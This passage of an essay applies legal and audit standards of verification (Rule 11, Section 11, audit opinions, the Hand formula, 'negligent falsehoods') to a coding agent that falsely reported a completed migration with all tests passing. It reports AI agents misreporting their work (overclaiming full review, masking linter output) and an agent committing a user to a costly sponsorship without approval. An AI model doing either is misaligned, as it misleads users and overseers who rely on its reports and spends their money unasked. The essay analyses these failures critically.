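> "The 412 tests I can run pass on the final version, after I fixed a refund bug my last edit had caused. I expect foreign-currency payments to work, because the new library handles them the same way, but someone still needs to run the 18 tests for them."

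"I expect" is acceptable here only if the agent has compared the two versions of that code.

Rule 11 rightly requires checking before reporting, but its enforcement suits agents less well. The 21-day safe harbor depends on an opponent who reads the filing closely and on having time to withdraw it. Lena has nobody looking for errors on her behalf, and the refunds fail on the first day. An agent also has to decide what is reasonable while it is working, perhaps thousands of times a day, whereas a judge can decide after hearing the whole story.

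### Section 11

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, whoever was responsible for the report would have to prove that they had made a reasonable investigation, and Lena would not have to prove that anyone was careless. WorldCom's underwriters similarly had to show more than a memo about a phone call. Even if the library's makers had promised that refunds would keep working, the agent could not simply rely on that promise, because it had just changed the surrounding code.

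The agent might then have written:

> "Version 7c41 passed 412 tests at 2:32 p.m., after my last edit. The test server's log is attached. The 18 tests of foreign-currency payments did not run, and I make no claim about those payments."

The main addition is the record. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit cannot establish that nothing is missing. A record can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. The program that runs the agent should therefore write the record, and the agent should not be able to choose what goes into it.

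A record does not make the checking any better, and an agent could attach 600 pages of output that Lena will never open.

### Audit standards

An auditor could not accept the agent's word that it had tested the site. She would want someone else to run the tests on the final version, and would ask whether they covered refunds well enough to support a claim about them. *AS 1105* distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, and 412 passing tests are weak evidence about refunds if only one of them involves a refund.

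Some developers already give a second agent instructions of this kind. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a paper on confirmation bias in agents that judge other agents' work, includes a prompt that tells the judge to run all the relevant tests itself. The judge must treat a claim such as "8 tests passing" as unverified, give no weight to an earlier expert's approval, and remember that passing tests may miss the behavior the user asked for.

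A report in the style of an audit opinion might read:

> "In our opinion, version 7c41 handles payments and refunds correctly in all material respects, except possibly for foreign-currency payments, which we could not test. We ran 412 tests on a clean copy and placed and refunded ten trial orders. Another reviewer can repeat each step from the attached file."

This is a qualified opinion, which fits because the gap is limited. If the 18 tests had been the only ones that contacted the payment company, the gap would have affected the whole migration, and the auditor would have had to disclaim an opinion.

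This report protects Lena best of the five, because the trial refunds might expose faults that no automated test covers. It also takes the most work, because someone independent has to redo part of the job. That extra work isn't worth doing for a change as minor as a button's color.

### The standards side by side

| | Deceit | Negligent misstatement | Rule 11 | Section 11 | Audit standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
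| What triggers the duty? | Making any statement, but the duty is only to be honest | Answering when someone will reasonably rely on it | Submitting the report | Issuing the report | Giving an opinion |
| What counts as checking? | No checking required | What a competent programmer would do | A reasonable inquiry before reporting | What a prudent person would do with his own property at stake | Enough relevant and reliable evidence, gathered under written standards |
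| When may the agent rely on others? | When it honestly believes them | When a competent programmer would | When it has judged for itself that their information is good enough | For parts an expert certified, unless there is a red flag | When it has tested what they supplied |
| Who has to prove the point? | Lena | Usually Lena | Lena in principle, though silence about the checking counts against the agent | Whoever answers for the agent | The agent's file has to show the work |
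| What may it say if checking is incomplete? | "I believe it works" | Anything true that makes the gap clear | A flagged claim, if it could not reasonably finish | Only what it has investigated | A qualified opinion or a disclaimer, with reasons |
| What follows a breach? | Damages for loss | Damages for loss | A sanction large enough to deter | Damages, up to a limit | Criticism from inspectors, and possibly a lawsuit |

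The burden of proof matters more for agents than for people because Lena cannot cross-examine the agent about its reasoning, and a later explanation from the model may be no more reliable than the first report. A log made at the time is better evidence than the report or the explanation.

### When another check is worth its cost

A duty to make a reasonable inquiry needs a stopping point. The best-known attempt to define one is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge.

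In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. The crew of a tug adjusted her lines badly, and all six barges drifted away. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but she sank because her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

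Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner was partly to blame for the attendant's absence. He wrote that the duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbor, that someone was likely to do it carelessly, and that it was fair to expect the owner to have an attendant aboard during working hours. The owner could recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking.

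Lena's agent could run the 412 tests again for about $2 of computing time, or ask for an engineer to spend a day placing and returning trial orders for $600. Let P be the chance that a further check would catch a serious fault that earlier checks had missed, and suppose two days of broken refunds cost the shop and its customers $8,000. The figures below are invented.

| Check | B | P | L | P × L | Worth doing? |
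|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the 412 tests again | $2 | 2% | $8,000 | $160 | Yes |
| A day of trial orders for the bookshop | $600 | 1% | $8,000 | $80 | No |
| A day of trial orders for a large retailer | $600 | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

The cheap check is worth running even if its chance of catching a fault is only one in 4,000. The expensive check is worth running only if the possible loss exceeds $60,000. An agent cannot work out the possible loss from the code, so someone has to tell it how much money passes through the site.

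The formula also shows when to stop checking. If the agent has just run the tests and changed nothing since, running them again will almost certainly find nothing new. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI graders, instructing them to finish as soon as the evidence allows because each extra step costs money.

Hand also rejected an excuse much like the agent's. The owner could not always defend an absence by showing that the attendant had tied up the barge properly before leaving, because conditions could change afterward. Similarly, the agent's tests were sound when it ran them, but it then edited the code.

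In Hand's formula, B is the burden of the missing precaution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) anticipates that developers will defend themselves by arguing that AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small in comparison. That argument misuses the formula by replacing B with the total value of the agents. The value of coding agents doesn't justify skipping a $2 test, just as the value of shipping didn't justify leaving the *Anna C* unattended.

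The formula also cannot justify a false sentence. An agent may skip a check whose burden outweighs its value, but saying that it skipped the check takes almost no effort. For the bookshop, the right report is "I did not place trial orders."

### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* contains the most developed proposal for judging what AI systems say. Evans and colleagues wrote it in 2021, before agents like Lena's were in ordinary use. They suggest that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods," statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. Evaluators would judge a statement in two steps:

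1. They would decide whether it is unacceptably likely to be false, using everything they know, including facts that emerged later.
2. They would decide whether an AI system could have recognized the problem at the time, using the information it had or could easily get.

In the second step, the evaluators would compare the system with others built for similar purposes. Suppose an AI system that sells hats claims the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have said something more accurate or "I don't know" in the same situation. Evans and colleagues would not lower the standard for a weaker system, because that would reward companies for deploying weak ones.

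Lena's agent fails both steps. Refunds were broken, and the log showed that 18 tests had not been run and that an edit was made after the others ran. Not knowing about the refunds does not excuse the agent if the information it "could easily access" includes the result of a six-minute test. On that reading, the proposal contains a duty of inquiry, although Evans and colleagues do not say how far an agent must go to get information it lacks.

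Comparing an agent with other systems has the same flaw as judging bankers by what bankers usually do, because an exaggerating agent looks normal if most agents exaggerate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Evans and colleagues foresaw the flaw in such comparisons and suggested that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, though they thought it might be expensive. For claims about tests, evaluators could avoid most of the expense by comparing the report with the log.

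Evans and colleagues also describe a technique, truthfulness amplification, that Lena could use at once. She could ask the agent, "Did all 430 tests pass on the version you delivered?" This question leaves less room for vagueness than the word "complete" does. The technique works only if the agent does not defend its first mistake with a second false statement, so Evans and colleagues propose testing whether systems do this.

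*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) questions whether truth is the right target. It objects that people often cannot settle whether a statement is true, because it may be vague or subjective, and that truthfulness may be an undesirable standard even when they can. The first objection is a serious problem for an AI system that discusses history or economics. It applies much less to "412 tests passed on version 7c41," but it does apply to "the migration is complete," which doesn't specify what counts as complete.

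*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adapts auditors' method to make such claims precise. Before anyone judges a claim, the parties agree on its scope, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. Lena could agree in advance that "all tests pass" means each of the 430 tests has a passing result in the test server's log, dated after the last edit. The log would then contradict the agent's claim. If the log had been lost, the claim would be undecidable.

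*Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, by contrast, counts a requirement as unmet if the grader cannot verify it, with a note explaining what is missing. This puts the burden of proof on the agent, just as Section 11 puts it on underwriters. This default is better for Lena, because a verdict of "undecidable" still leaves her guessing whether she can put the site online.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

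Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard." Despite its name, it sets out what developers must do. They would have to build four features into an agent:

- It describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation first. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects other people, or has serious legal or financial consequences.
- It shows the user how certain it is and where its information came from when she might rely on its advice for an important decision.
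- It checks regularly that its work still matches what the user asked for. One way is to verify sources before making factual claims.
- It leaves a record that nobody can secretly change, covering its instructions, its actions and the user's approvals.

The first feature addresses cases like one the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

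Yao argues that judges can apply this standard more easily than one about the quality of an AI's output, because they only need to establish whether the features exist. If the company that controlled the log didn't keep it properly, a court could draw inferences against the company or make it prove its case. That is a sensible response to missing evidence, and it partly resembles Section 11's burden of proof.

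But a standard about features can miss a false report. Suppose Lena's agent had asked, "The migration is complete and all tests pass. Shall I put it online?" She would have said yes because of the same false claim. Only the third feature would have helped, and only if the developer had made the agent check its claims against its log before sending them. Yao mentions source verification as one option among several, but it ought to be compulsory for agents' reports.

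### Who should owe the duty

An agent cannot be sued, pay damages or lose a license, so the likely target is the company that runs it, as Henderson and colleagues point out. A duty on the agent itself can only be a design goal that developers train and test for.

One alternative is to leave the duty with the user, as American courts do with lawyers who file AI-generated citations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which a registered professional keeps the duty but fulfills it before the agent acts, by setting the agent's limits and deciding the questions it refers back to her. The professional's customers then have someone to hold responsible, but one person can oversee only so much. Leaving the duty with the user also fits Lena's case badly because the report misled her, even though she may owe her own customers a duty to test the site. If she alone bears the losses from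 false reports, the companies that could make the reports more accurate have less reason to do so.

Yao compares a user like Lena to someone who hires an independent contractor. She chose the goal, and the agent chose the methods, including which tests to run. Someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods, so Yao would place liability for an agent's dangerous methods on the developer or on the deployer, the company that sets up the agent for a particular use. The user would bear a larger share if she knowingly switched off the safeguards. A professional who relies on an agent's advice would also have a duty to question it, as long as the agent showed her how uncertain it was.

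Other papers also focus mainly on the companies' responsibility. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for a "reasonable AI developer" standard and says developers should have to act on what their logs show. It compares logs to the radios that tugboat owners once neglected to carry, which courts expected them to use for weather warnings regardless of the custom of the trade. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports proposals to hold companies liable for defective design or to make them give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law needs no new category, because it makes no difference whether a false statement comes from a person's mental slip or from a carelessly operated machine under her control.

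Under California's AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend themselves simply by arguing that it acted autonomously. The law does not determine how to divide the blame among developers, modifiers and users.

The best way to divide it is to ask who could have prevented each fault most cheaply. In Lena's case:

- The developer could have made the agent compare "all tests pass" with its log. One change would improve the reports of every user.
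- The deployer could have supplied the password for the test server and told the agent that the site handles money.
- Lena could have held back foreign-currency payments until the 18 tests had run, but only if the report had told her about them.

On these facts, the developer bears most of the blame, because the false sentence prevented Lena from doing her part. If the agent had reported the missing tests and she had gone ahead anyway, she would have been largely responsible for any fault in foreign-currency payments.

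Holding the developer strictly liable, with no due-diligence defense, as the law does a securities issuer, would go too far. Unlike an issuer, the developer may never see the work it is liable for and may earn only a few dollars from the job. Strict liability is easier to defend for the claim that a test ran and passed, since the agent's software can check that every time.

### Would a duty to verify work?

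A lawyer who has paid a $15,000 fine will probably read the next case before citing it, but a model has no savings or career to protect. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems need not care about their social standing and may not exist long enough for a reputation to matter. They also worry that punishing the people behind a system is a weaker control, because it may be unclear who deployed it or whether a falsehood was accidental.

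The best reply is that deterrence is only one way to change behavior, and a crude one. A fine on one lawyer may leave thousands of others citing cases they haven't read, but a developer can change every later report by changing the software. Evans and colleagues suggest that some systems might eventually be unable to break the standard. That is realistic for a statement like "412 tests passed," if the software fills in the number from the log, but too much to expect for "the migration is complete." AI companies still need a reason to do this work, and they respond to lost customers and lawsuits much as other businesses do.

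A duty to check can also become a formality. Steven Feldman put his brief through three rounds of AI review without reading the cases. Agents can go through empty checks like this much faster. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered the output of a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms," which shows that the linter ran but not what it found.

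No rule can guarantee thoughtful checking, but a good one makes empty checks easy to spot. Yang and colleagues propose that the person accepting the work ask which required outcome the evidence establishes. When an agent corrects a report, it should name the claim it is withdrawing. Someone outside the process can then repeat a few checks at random. The confirmation requests in the Reasonable Agent Standard are more likely to become empty checks because, as Yao admits, users may get into the habit of approving them without reading.

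Agents could also protect themselves by filling every report with warnings. Henderson and colleagues expected many users to dismiss ChatGPT's warning about mistakes as boilerplate, and noted that ChatGPT's app store page advertised "Instant Answers." Evans and colleagues argue that constant caveats irritate customers, who will prefer systems that use fewer of them. That preference may limit caveats in a competitive market, but a company afraid of lawsuits could decide that irritating its customers would cost less than being sued.

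A stronger answer is to give no credit for general warnings. "AI can make mistakes" is true of every report, so it cannot help Lena decide what to do about this one. "The 18 foreign-currency tests did not run" is specific to her project and shows what work remains. A rule could protect agents only when they give specific warnings about gaps large enough to matter. Auditors' qualified opinions work this way.

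The hardest objection to answer is that better reports will make users careless. Henderson and colleagues predicted that as AI systems improve, their remaining mistakes will surprise people more, even if people are warned. Suppose 20% of an agent's reports are false, and Lena, who knows this, checks half of the reports thoroughly. She acts on a false report 10% of the time. If a new duty cuts the share of false reports to 2% and she stops checking altogether, she acts on a false one 2% of the time. But if the duty cuts the share only to 12% and she still stops checking, she acts on a false one 12% of the time, which is more often than before.

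It is sensible to rely on reports once they are accurate enough, as underwriters rely on audited accounts. It is dangerous while reports sound more reliable than they are. A company that advertises verified reports should therefore have to publish how often they are false, as measured by someone outside the company, so that users like Lena can decide how much to check. Even a low error rate can mislead if the remaining errors are the serious ones. Lena might reasonably stop checking reports about page layouts but still run a test refund herself whenever the payment code changes.
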